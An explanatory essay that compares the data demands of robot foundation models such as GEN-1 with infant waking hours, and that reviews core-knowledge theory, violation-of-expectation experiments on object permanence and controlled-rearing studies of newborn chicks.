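# Infant learning and the data demands of robot foundation models

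## What infants and robots have to learn, and how the data are counted

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on varied recordings of physical activity. Engineers can adapt it to many tasks and sometimes to many robots. The recordings show hands or grippers folding, packing and assembling things, and the network learns from them which movement should follow from what its cameras see. Infants begin to develop the same skills without such recordings. Around their first birthday, most reach for what they want, look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and stand or take a few steps.

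Measured in hours, infants and robot models seem to learn from very different amounts of experience. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day (a round figure that ignores the longer sleeps of the first months) has lived through 3,650 waking hours by the end of the first year. That amount, one infant waking year, is the unit used here for comparing infants with machines. In *GEN-1*, an April 2026 announcement, the robotics company Generalist reported training a model on over half a million hours of recorded physical activity. Half a million hours is about 137 infant waking years.

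There are three candidate explanations. Infants may start with priors, meaning anything a learner has before the experience in question that makes some conclusions or actions easier to reach than others. They may learn more from each hour because brains have a better way of learning than robot networks do. Or dividing one count of hours by the other may mean very little, because an hour of a baby's life and an hour of somebody packing phones are not the same kind of data. All three could be partly true. The first two also overlap, since a better way of learning may itself be inborn.

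The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke gives priors the main role in learning. As Marlene Berke and Julian Jara-Ettinger summarize her position in a commentary printed with her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), people need much less data than machines to reach a common-sense understanding of the world because they have inborn knowledge and language. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the machines' data consist of.

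### From a recording to a trained network

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a method usually called behavioral cloning, because the network copies an expert's moves. For example, a person steers two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass while a computer records the robot's state and camera images many times a second. Software then splits the recording into pairs, each containing an observation (the camera images and the arms' positions at one instant) and the action that came next, such as a set of joint angles. The network predicts the action from the observation, and the training program compares the prediction with what the person did. Gradient descent then adjusts each of the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.

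A common measure of the discrepancy between the recorded action a* and the predicted action â is their squared distance, ‖a* − â‖², which appears in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025). The model in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) outputs 100 actions a second, and at that rate an hour of recording yields 360,000 such comparisons. Neighboring moments are nearly alike, so these should not be counted as 360,000 separate lessons.

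Engineers usually pretrain the network on a large, mixed dataset, then post-train it more briefly on a specific task or robot. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, built its model π0 from internet-scale images and text, open robot datasets and its own recordings from eight different robots. Users can then prompt the model or fine-tune it. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, using only recordings from devices that people wore while they worked. It then trained the model on about one hour of robot data per task, which was the model's first exposure to both the task and the robot's body.

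How much data GEN-1 needed depends on whether the count includes the half million hours before the last hour, which serve as a prior for it. GEN-1 appears to learn faster than any baby if only post-training counts, but a fair comparison that includes all of the network's training data should also consider what evolution contributed to the baby.

Some networks in the field, called world models, predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action, instead of predicting actions. They can also learn from video without logged actions, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of training data for robots.

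A zero-shot test is a test on a task, place or object for which the model had no specific training, so the term is clear only when we know which of these was new. In the GEN-0 work, it refers to a long task that Generalist held out of training. Generalist measured the model's prediction error on this task, but no robot attempted it. In the GEN-1.5 work, "zero-shot sim-to-real transfer" refers to a real robot doing a task just after engineers placed a simulated demonstration in the network's 30-second memory. The network had not been trained on simulation or on the task, but the demonstration gave it a worked example.

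### Where the recordings come from

Language models were trained on text that already existed. Potter cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of good, accessible text, and notes that no equivalent stock of robot data exists, so someone has to make it. Ye and colleagues arrange the ways of making it as a pyramid, with scarce data that exactly fit a robot at the top and plentiful data that fit it loosely further down.

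Teleoperation data are recordings of a robot that a person steers, so they contain only actions that robot can perform. Every hour of data requires a robot, an operator and somebody to reset the scene. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record ends up being useful. Generalist also describes such data as slower and less fluid, and blames delay, poor visibility and missing force feedback. The company has an interest in criticizing teleoperation because it collects its data another way, but Potter reports the same clumsiness.

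People can collect handheld-gripper data without a robot, in kitchens and workshops. A person does the task holding an instrumented gripper, which carries a camera and tracks its own position and opening. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, lists images, motion-sensor readings and the gripper's pose among the data these devices record. Because no robot arm is recorded, the actions are gripper targets that software must still map onto some robot's joints. *EgoLive* (2026), which introduces a large video dataset, adds that these tools usually suit particular robots and transfer poorly to others.

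Egocentric video comes from a camera on the head or body of the person acting. It is cheap to collect and shows how people use all five fingers. But *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) finds that most of it contains no action labels a robot could execute, and that the human body, sensors and viewpoint all differ from the robot's. The video also records contact only visually, so a network has to infer how hard a thumb presses on a lid.

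Simulation provides executable actions, contact points and a record of whether each attempt succeeded, all of which video lacks. Many simulated robots can run in parallel, and each extra hour of data costs almost nothing. But the simulated physics is approximate. *ActiveUMI* (2025) describes the drawbacks of the two sources as a reality gap for simulation and an embodiment gap for human video.

None of these closely resembles an infant's waking hour, which includes sight, touch, the felt position of the limbs, the infant's own motor commands and their results, often failures. Ye and colleagues list touch and recovery from failure among the signals that remain scarce in robot datasets. In the clothes-folding experiments they describe, further expert demonstrations brought diminishing returns, while human corrections at the points where the robot failed kept helping. The closest robotic parallel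 to infant learning may be a project like QT-Opt, from 2018, in which robots practiced grasping by themselves, making 580,000 attempts in 800 hours.

Teleoperated robots also have an advantage over infants, because they are given the correct motor commands at every instant. Nobody ever shows a baby the correct muscle commands for picking up a spoon. An hour of teleoperation therefore provides less sensory data than an hour of infant experience, but much more information about which actions to take.

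### What an hour counts

Ye and colleagues calculate a dataset's size in hours by dividing the number of frames by the frame rate and then by 3,600, counting simultaneous footage from several cameras only once. Counting demonstrations instead can be very misleading because their lengths vary widely. A QT-Opt attempt lasted about five seconds, while the average recording in FurnitureBench, a dataset of furniture assembly, lasts more than two and a half minutes.

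The hours below for open collections come from Ye and colleagues, and those for GEN-0 and GEN-1 from Generalist.

| Collection | Contents | Hours | Infant waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 76,000 recordings of single robot arms | 350 | 0.1 |
| AgiBot World Beta | 1 million recordings of two-armed robots | 2,976 | 0.8 |
| ABC-130K | 130,700 robot recordings, 197 tasks | 3,591 | 1.0 |
| DataPyramid | Parts of six dataset families, some of it simulated | 10,208 | 2.8 |
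| GEN-0 | Manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces | 270,000 | 74 |
| GEN-1 | People working with wearable recording devices | over 500,000 | over 137 |

Of the datasets recorded entirely on physical robots for which the survey lists a duration, ABC-130K is the longest, at almost exactly one infant waking year. The factor of 137 therefore describes one company's data. It does not establish how much data robots in general need, or even the minimum for that company, which used the data it had.

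The hours also differ in content. A baby spends a good part of the day being fed, carried and changed, whereas a manipulation dataset is nearly all manipulation. A baby also sees the same few rooms and people, while GEN-0's data come from thousands of sites. Generalist found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and Ye and colleagues say much the same about robot data in general. The two learners are also judged on different tasks. GEN-1 folds boxes very reliably and one-year-olds don't, but they haven't spent the year practicing it.

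### Core knowledge and its rivals

The dispute about what infants start with is much older than robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), nativists hold that important elements of our understanding of the world are part of our initial condition, and empiricists deny it. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, similarly asks what emerges before children's first contacts with the objects of their knowledge and what emerges through those contacts. The labels are most useful when applied to one domain at a time. Nativism about a domain is the view that much of what infants know about it is present before they experience it, and empiricism is the view that little is. One person can hold different views about different domains. Spelke, for example, is a nativist about objects but treats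 the words of a particular language as slowly learned.

Core knowledge is Spelke's thesis that infants are born with a few systems for representing objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. Each system is abstract and narrow. The object system represents things as holding together (cohesion), moving along unbroken paths (continuity) and not passing through other things (solidity), but it does not represent what a shoe is for. Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously and persist into adulthood, and researchers have found similar ones in other animals where they have looked. Much of the evidence comes from the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers infer what infants expect from how much longer they look at an impossible event than at a possible one. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler, in another commentary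 on her book, object that looking time is too limited a behavior to support such rich conclusions.

Classical empiricists held that newborns have senses, a capacity for association, and little more. Modern empiricists grant newborns rather more, but deny that it amounts to knowledge. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996) separate three levels at which biology might constrain development: representations (the detailed pattern of connections in the cortex), architectures (the general layout of the learning system), and timing. They argue that infants could be born knowing physics or grammar only if biology constrained the detailed connections. They also warn that an adult brain may have something very like a dedicated faculty for objects without having started out with one, so finding such a faculty in adults does not show that it is innate.

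Architectural nativism, the view that the learning machinery is innate but the knowledge is learned, falls between the camps. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) uses the term to discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and notes that innate mechanisms do not obviously require innate concepts, but do not rule them out either.

### Five things that go by the name "innate"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using one word for different things a learner might start with, which would reduce the experience it needs by different amounts.

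Spelke is referring to knowledge of the world. Her revised definition counts a system as innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things that system deals with. This standard is demanding but testable, at least in animals whose early experience an experimenter can control.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that he and other nativists have often argued for innate mechanisms that enable learning, as opposed to innate knowledge of specific facts. Machines have such mechanisms too. A convolutional network passes the same small filter over every part of an image, so after learning a shape in one corner it doesn't have to relearn it in another. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, calls convolution an innate prior and explains that priors help because a learner that can narrow down what it is looking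 for has fewer hypotheses to search.

Attention biases contain hardly any knowledge. Newly hatched chicks turn toward face-like patterns and things that move like animals, then learn what their mother looks like from whatever they find there. Giorgio Vallortigara, also commenting on Spelke, notes that the pattern of a polecat's face attracts chicks as well as a hen's. *The brain as a probabilistic transducer* (2021) bases its account of innateness on this idea. In its model, the inborn part of the network mainly determines what the learner notices and learns early on, and all later learning builds on that.

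Reflexes and spontaneous activity also give infants data. Newborns try and fail to touch a moving object just out of reach, and each attempt produces information about their arms. Spelke describes recordings from fetal mice in which signals from the retina, before the animal has seen anything, simulate the visual flow of moving through a scene. If human fetuses have something similar, part of their training happens before the 3,650-hour count begins.

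The innate advantage people most easily overlook is the body. Soft fingertips conform to an object without instructions, and the eyes face the area where the hands work. Robot foundation models also start with built-in help. When an operator or a network specifies where the gripper should go, standard software can compute the joint angles that put it there, a problem infants spend months on. A fair comparison has to account for what both infants and robots start with.

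### What a prior could save

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation spent on training. Generalist's version for data, in the GEN-0 work, is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in recorded action trajectories, and L is the network's error at predicting actions on a later task after a fixed amount of post-training. D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. D_c is the amount of data at which the predicted error equals 1, and α determines how steeply error falls as data increases. The curve describes prediction error, which is related to success on a real robot but not the same. It also lets the error approach zero, which can't be quite right, since two competent people will do the same job with different movements.

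Dividing the error by a factor of k requires multiplying the data by k^(1/α), so smaller exponents require much more data. For illustration, halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data if α = 0.1, and 2^5, or 32, times as much if α = 0.2.

A prior can enter this formula in two places. It can lower D_c, and if D_c falls to a tenth, the learner needs a tenth of the data to reach any given level of error. It can also raise α, in which case the saving grows as the target error falls. Suppose two learners share the same D_c, but one has an exponent of 0.1 and the other 0.2. To get the error down to one half, they need 1,024 and 32 times D_c, a 32-fold difference. To get it down to one quarter, they need 1,048,576 and 1,024 times D_c, a 1,024-fold difference.

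The formula describes networks and applies to infants only by analogy. At α = 0.1, having 137 times as much data lowers the error by only about 39 percent, so a huge difference in hours can go with a fairly modest difference in skill. Quite different priors could also account for the same factor of 137. An infant might have a D_c 137 times lower than the robot's. Or, if the target is a quarter of the starting error, an exponent of about 0.155 instead of 0.1 would have the same effect. To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure error at several amounts of data, in learners with and without the prior.

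## Hidden objects and what babies expect in the first months

A learner that already expects solid objects to go on existing when out of sight has less to learn about boxes and hands. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies lack this expectation, called object permanence, for most of their first year. When he covered an attractive toy with a cloth, infants under about eight or nine months didn't try to lift the cloth, although they could lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget thought that for them the toy had ceased to exist. In his theory, infants build up the idea of a lasting object by coordinating their own actions, which would take a lot of experience, since nine months includes about 2,700 waking hours.

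But to search under a cloth, an infant has to move the cloth and then grasp the toy, and infants only begin to combine actions like this at around nine months. Younger infants might know where the toy is but be unable to organize the actions needed to get it. To find out, psychologists needed a test that didn't require infants to use their hands.

### What infants look at

Babies look less at a display the more they see it, which psychologists call habituation, and look longer again when they notice a change. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used this to test what four-month-olds see when one object partly hides another. They showed 16 infants a rod sliding back and forth behind a block that covered its middle. Once looking time had fallen by half, they removed the block and showed either the complete rod or two short pieces with a gap where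 the block had been. Infants looked at the broken rod for 32.2 seconds longer than they had at the last habituation display, and at the complete rod for only 0.6 seconds longer. In a comparison group of 16, who had seen the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still, the increases were 7.9 and 8.2 seconds. The first group had apparently seen the moving ends as parts of one object.

They did not do this when the rod stood still. In a second experiment with 48 infants, the 16 who saw a stationary rod behind the block looked 4.6 seconds longer at the broken rod and 3.5 seconds longer at the complete one, which is not a real difference. Yet the rod's two visible ends were the same color and lined up exactly, and an adult would easily see that they belong together.

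Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, moved on to an object that disappears completely. A wooden screen, hinged like a drawbridge, swung up and over through 180 degrees until 21 infants, aged five months and 12 days on average, had lost interest in it. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event the screen stopped when it reached the box, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event it carried on through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, and then swung back to reveal the box unharmed. (The trick relied on a one-way mirror and a second chamber with no box in it.)

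The five-month-olds looked longer at the longer, impossible swing than at the shorter one (p = 0.0004). If the hidden box no longer existed for them, the shorter swing should have interested them more, because it was new. When the box was beside the screen and out of its way, 22 other infants had no overall preference.

In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the test with younger babies. The table gives their average looking times per trial, in seconds.

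| Average age | What stood behind the screen | Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months 14 days | Box | 12 | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4 months 14 days | Nothing | 12 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3 months 24 days, fast habituators | Box | 9 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 months 24 days, slow habituators | Box | 11 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3 months 15 days, fast habituators | Toy | 12 | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 months 15 days, slow habituators | Toy | 12 | 23.2 | 26.4 |

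In the youngest group, only the infants who had quickly lost interest in the empty screen showed the effect. Baillargeon noticed this after finding no effect in the group as a whole, and dividing a sample after seeing the results can easily produce patterns that aren't real. She therefore tested 24 more infants, using a Mr. Potato Head toy instead of the box, divided them by the same criterion and got the same result. Still, the evidence for object permanence at three and a half months comes from 21 of the 44 infants who saw the screen pass through something.

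Spelke and three colleagues tested even younger infants in 1992. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment in which babies of two and a half months watched a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, toward a wall. When the screen went up, the ball was resting either against the near side of the wall or beyond it, and infants looked significantly longer when it was beyond. The ball could have got there only by passing through the wall or by skipping part of its path, so the test bears on continuity as well as solidity. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood describes another of the 1992 experiments, in which four-month-olds watched an object fall behind a screen that hid a solid shelf. They looked longer when the object was then revealed on the floor beneath the shelf than when it was on top.

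### From longer looks to core knowledge

These infants could not yet crawl, and the youngest could barely reach, so they can't have learned the expectation the way Piaget described. They could still have learned it by watching, though Spelke argues against this in *What Babies Know* (2022), mainly from the odd pattern of what infants can and cannot do.

Four-month-olds perceive the visible ends of a partly hidden rod as connected when the ends move together, and they ignore matching color and alignment. The rod must move through the room, not just across the baby's view. When experimenters moved the baby's chair along with the rod, keeping the rod's image in the same place in the baby's view, infants still saw one connected rod. When only the chair moved, the image shifted but infants did not see the rod as connected.

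Fei Xu and Susan Carey found that ten-month-olds seem to use the paths objects take, rather than what the objects are, to work out how many there are. A toy duck and a child's shoe came out in turn from opposite sides of one large screen, never both at once. When the screen was removed, the infants looked about equally long at one object and at two, as if a single object might have been both duck and shoe. They had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, because they had looked longer while the objects were appearing than infants who saw two identical shoes. When there were two separate screens with an empty gap between them, infants did look longer if removing the screens revealed only one object.

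Spelke argues that this profile is what a narrow, specialized system would produce, whereas general learning should pick up on colors and shapes too. She adopts a proposal by Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the system works like the physics engine in a video game, which uses each object's position, size and motion to compute where everything will be a moment later. Such a model can predict where a hidden ball has gone. She guesses that newborns have this system because brain activity before birth simulates moving solid bodies.

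The odd limits hint at a specialized system, but a learner with blurry eyesight would also learn about moving things first, since they stand out best, and would come to rely on motion without such a system. Bremner, Slater and Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, call the core-knowledge account a dominant one, though it has plenty of critics. Some commentators on Spelke's book doubt that core knowledge is a distinct kind of cognition, since infants also sort speech sounds into categories early, automatically and in abstract terms.

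Other researchers have tested how firmly the principles hold later in life. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025), adults and children aged four to six watched on-screen events that violated solidity or continuity, then predicted what would happen next. They set the principles aside after only a small amount of counterevidence. This may not weaken Spelke's account much, because deliberate predictions about a screen belong to what she calls belief, and she holds that core knowledge operates below belief.

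### Did the infants just prefer what was familiar?

The rotating screen has an awkward feature. Infants had spent several minutes watching the screen swing through 180 degrees, so the impossible event was also the one with the familiar movement. Babies usually prefer what is new, but when they haven't finished taking something in they often go on looking at it. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned this into a model that can be tested:

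Looking time = L ± C_S ± C_B ± P

L is an infant's general level of looking. The model adds C_S if the screen's swing differs from the one in the habituation phase and subtracts it if the swing is the same. C_B works the same way for the presence of the box. The model adds P if the event is impossible and subtracts it if it is possible. In the original experiment, looking time should be L − C_S + C_B + P for the impossible event and L + C_S + C_B − P for the possible one. The first exceeds the second by 2(P − C_S). Infants may therefore look longer at the impossible event because impossibility surprises them (a positive P) or merely because they like the familiar swing (a negative C_S).

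To separate the two, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants of about five and a half months to one of three events, 12 infants per event, then tested them all on those three events and a fourth. Changes in the screen and the box accounted for looking times well, and adding P barely improved the fit (p = 0.92). The 12 infants who had the same preparation as in the original study looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and the possible one for 18.7. The difference was not significant, but infants who understood object permanence would have been expected to look longer at the impossible event. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who saw the empty screen for three trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who saw it for seven. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen raised a similar objection the same year, after testing eight-month-olds.

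The control groups are the best answer to this. With nothing in the screen's path, neither swing is impossible, so P drops out and the difference in looking is simply −2C_S. For Baillargeon's 4.5-month-olds that difference was 15.1 − 16.2, or −1.1 seconds, which makes C_S about 0.55 and suggests, if anything, a slight preference for novelty. With the box in place the difference was 11.5 seconds, which puts P at about 6.3. Each group had only 12 babies, so the figures are rough, but a preference for the familiar swing can't explain why babies looked longer at it only when the box was there.

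Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) add in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* that the slow habituators, who had presumably taken in the least, should have been the ones to prefer the familiar swing, but they weren't. They also warn that showing infants more than two different test events can confuse them, which might be why an effect disappeared in a study that used four. Baillargeon is defending her own method, but the point about the slow habituators still holds. Bogartz and colleagues did establish that preferences for the familiar are real and vary between babies, so a looking experiment without a good control group provides little evidence.

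Marshall Haith objected more broadly that researchers were reading adult reasoning into baby behavior. He thought a brief sensory trace of the box, or any number of other simple mechanisms, might make a baby look longer. When one such mechanism is ruled out, there is always another. Margoni and colleagues concede that this is partly right, but reply that many of the alternatives are themselves far-fetched.

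In a 1987 experiment, infants aged five and a half months watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window cut high in it. The rabbit did not appear in the window, and infants looked longer when it was tall enough that it should have. According to one skeptical account, the infants attended only to a thin strip of the scene at the height of the rabbit's face, so they noticed the window only on trials with the tall rabbit. For this to be true, infants would have to notice a large new window on one trial and miss it on the next, several times over.

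A variation on the rabbit experiment is even harder to explain away. Some infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, which suggested that one rabbit went behind it and a second came out. These infants then looked equally long at the tall and short rabbits' trips. The trips and any sensory trace they left were the same as before, but the infants now had a way to make sense of them.

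Shari Liu, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out in an interview with OneNeuro (2024) that a ball hanging in midair is both physically wrong and new to babies. They might look at it longer for either reason. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which Liu co-wrote, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months and found that visual novelty and violated expectations affect looking independently. The critics were right that these experiments partly measure novelty, but across the whole literature novelty doesn't fully explain the results.

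### Why infants don't reach for what they seem to expect

If babies of three and a half months know that a hidden box is still there, we need to explain why babies twice that age don't retrieve a toy from under a cloth. Baillargeon first suggested that they have difficulty putting two actions in order. But she recognized a weakness in this explanation, because Piaget had watched infants of three and four months pull a chain to shake a toy at the other end, which also uses one object to affect another.

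Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested the idea in 1997 by teaching seven-month-olds to retrieve toys with simple actions such as pulling a towel. The infants did so more often when the toy was behind a transparent screen than behind an opaque one. Both cases required the same movements, so trouble with sequences of actions can't explain the difference. Munakata proposed that infants' representations of hidden objects strengthen gradually with experience, and that a weak representation is enough to make them look longer but not to make them reach.

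This position is more moderate than Piaget's or Spelke's, and it fits much of the evidence. It has some trouble explaining how much detail infants keep track of, since those in the rabbit experiment had to track a hidden rabbit's height as well as its existence. It also doesn't explain where the faint version came from.

At about nine months, infants will search for a toy hidden at one place, A, but after finding it there they often search at A again even after watching someone hide it at B. Piaget took this A-not-B error as a sign that they still tied the toy to their own earlier action. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who led the dynamic-systems school in developmental psychology, thought it had little to do with a concept of objects. They argued that a reach results from competing influences at that moment, including a fading memory of seeing the toy at B and a memory of reaching to A that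 gets stronger with every repetition. Smith, Thelen and colleagues later supported this account by producing the error with only lids on a table and nothing hidden. They also greatly reduced the error by standing the baby up between the A and B trials, which changed how the next reach would feel.

Spelke's side can accept most of this. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* cites experiments in which eight-month-old infants looked longer when someone retrieved a toy from the wrong one of two places. On their view, the infants know roughly where the toy is, even when they reach for the wrong place out of habit. Thelen and Smith would answer that infants assemble a look on the spot, just as they do a reach, so looking is no better evidence of what they know. Neither side has shown that one of these behaviors is always more reliable than the other.

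The gap between looking and acting is still present at age two. Hood adapted the 1992 shelf experiments into search tasks for two-year-olds, who failed to show any knowledge of solidity or support. Clumsiness doesn't explain the failure, since toddlers can open doors and find toys. Perhaps it is easier to notice afterward that something has gone wrong than to work out beforehand where an object must be. This matters for comparisons with robots, because expectations that children can't yet use to guide their reach give them less of a head start on physical skills than the looking experiments alone suggest.

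### Newborns and newer measurements

Testing newborns is the obvious way to settle whether the expectation is innate. Alan Slater and colleagues did this in 1990 with the moving rod. Afterward, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces and found a whole rod new. Four-month-olds do the opposite. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns responded like four-month-olds when the rod jumped rapidly from one position to the next, as it would appear to under a strobe light, instead of sliding.

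Spelke takes the second result as a sign that the ability is present at birth and depends on the superior colliculus, an older part of the brain below the cortex that responds to this kind of motion. On her reading, Slater's newborns had the ability but couldn't make use of smooth motion. An empiricist can reply that newborns who need special motion to succeed must still learn to succeed with ordinary objects, and have about four months to do so. Both experiments used a rod whose ends stayed in view, so neither shows that newborns expect a fully hidden object to persist.

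Researchers have also looked for signs of surprise other than longer looking, such as widened pupils. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) reports the effect at 18 months but not at ten. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports no clear effect across different kinds of event at nine to ten months. These results challenge the view that the question was settled in 1987, but they are null results from a different measure, and the absence of pupil widening is weak evidence that a baby expected nothing.

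Small samples are another reason for caution. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* describes an attempt by 37 laboratories to repeat a famous finding that babies prefer characters who help others. The original finding did not concern hidden objects, but it also began with small groups of babies. The new analysis included 567 infants, some of whom saw a nonsocial version with an inanimate object. Among those who saw the social version, 49.34 percent preferred the helper, about the rate expected by chance.

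The San Mateo Daily Journal's *2-month-olds see the world in a more complex way than scientists thought* describes a 2026 study in which researchers scanned the brains of 130 awake two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from a dozen categories, such as trees and animals. Different categories produced different patterns of brain activity. Two-month-olds have been awake for only about 600 hours, so babies' brains sort what they see very early, whether from birth or through fast learning. The study did not test responses to hidden objects, so it doesn't show whether two-month-olds have object permanence.

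### What surprised infants do next

In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson studied how expectations are useful to babies. They tested 110 infants aged 11 months, according to Scientific American's *Babies Are Drawn to Objects That Defy Expectation*. Some infants watched a toy seem to pass through a wall, defy gravity or turn up in an unexpected place, while others watched a toy behave normally. Stahl and Feigenson then taught the infants that the toy made a particular sound. Infants who had seen the toy do something surprising learned this better than those who had seen it behave normally.

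When allowed to play, the surprised infants also chose that toy over a new one. Those who had seen it go through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. Liu (2024) writes that such behavior looks as if infants are trying to explain the outcome.

This suggests that a prior can save data by guiding what a baby examines, and not just by supplying facts. A baby who expects walls to stop things can tell which of the day's thousands of events are worth a second look, and can then experiment on the right object. The networks described earlier learn from recordings that other people chose, so they can't pick up a box that behaved oddly and bang it. Stahl and Feigenson's infants had been awake for about 3,300 hours in their lives, so they may have learned the expectations that guided them, but those expectations would save the same amount of data whether they were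 learned or innate.

### Innate, or learned within about 1,000 hours

At 3,650 waking hours a year, an infant is awake for about 304 hours a month. The youngest infants who passed the screen test, at 3.5 months, had therefore been awake for about 1,065 hours, and those who watched the ball and the wall, at 2.5 months, for about 760. Both figures are on the high side because very young babies sleep more than this assumes. Infants either have these expectations from birth or acquire them within about 1,000 waking hours, before they can reach properly. A thousand hours is less than a third of the length of ABC-130K, the longest real-robot dataset in the earlier table.

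Baillargeon recognized in 1987 that her results could not show whether babies are born with the belief that hidden objects still exist, or with a learning mechanism that arrives at it from a few relevant observations, such as seeing their own hands pass in front of and behind things. Either kind of baby would look longer at the impossible event at three and a half months, and looking time measures only what a baby expects on the day of the test.

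Testing younger babies is of limited help because they can fail a test for many reasons. Margoni and colleagues mention an experiment in which 4.5-month-old girls noticed an object rolling through an obstacle and boys did not. Boys' depth vision matures later, so they couldn't tell whether the obstacle was in the way. When the layout was clearer, both boys and girls noticed at two and a half months. Babies may therefore have an expectation before they can see well enough to show it.

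Researchers also can't plot how the expectation strengthens with hours of experience, as they would to identify learning in a network. Margoni and colleagues stress that measuring looking time gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a difference in looking twice as large doesn't mean an expectation twice as strong. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to control what a learner has seen before the test. They can't ethically do this with human babies, but they can with newly hatched chicks.

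## Newborn chicks raised in controlled surroundings

A chick can walk and look after itself on the day it hatches, so an experimenter can hatch it in the dark, house it alone and control everything it sees from then on. Chicks also imprint, meaning that they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see (normally their mother) and try to stay close to it. A chick that recognizes this object, or knows where it has gone, walks to it, and this behavior is easier to interpret than a baby looking longer at something.

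Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has automated these experiments. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup. The laboratory incubates eggs in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry each hatchling to its own white chamber, 66 centimeters long and 42 wide. Two opposite walls are screens, which display the only objects the chick sees. Cameras track the chick 24 hours a day, so each bird provides hundreds of trials.

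### One object, seen from new angles

In an experiment Wood published in 2013, 35 chicks each spent their first week with one virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds and was never shown from any other direction. In the second week, the chicks were tested for 20 minutes every hour, with the familiar object on one wall of the chamber and an unfamiliar one on the other. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the range at which the chick had seen its own, so on most trials it was the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen in the first week. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that 87 percent of the chicks still recognized their own object across the new views.

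A chick that sleeps half the time is awake for about 84 hours in its first week. A baby takes eight or nine days to reach the same total.

Chicks can also tell an object from its background with very little evidence. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment in which chicks spent five days with a single object turning in front of a single background. The two always appeared together, so a learner that tracked only co-occurrence would have no reason to separate them. The chicks still recognized the object on new backgrounds.

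Chicks still need the right kind of experience. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience*, Wood and Wood (2018) raised some chicks with an object that moved smoothly and others with one that did not move smoothly. The second group was worse at recognizing the object from new angles and at telling it from other objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

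The evidence that objects must also move slowly is weaker. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which fast motion distorted what chicks remembered of an object. But Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, failed to reproduce a related finding, that chicks with equal experience of slow and fast objects prefer the slow one. His chicks showed no preference when the object was a plain cube, and strongly preferred the fast object when the shapes were like those in the original work. Preferring an object is different from recognizing it, so the recognition results may still hold.

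### Objects that go out of sight

Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Cinzia Chiandetti tested chicks with real objects and screens long before Wood used virtual objects. Regolin and Vallortigara found that chicks imprinted on a cardboard triangle later preferred a triangle with a bar across its middle to one with a gap there. The chicks apparently filled in the hidden part, as four-month-old babies do with the moving rod. In *The Cognitive Chicken*, Vallortigara (2006) treats this as a basic visual process in which memory and knowledge play only a secondary part.

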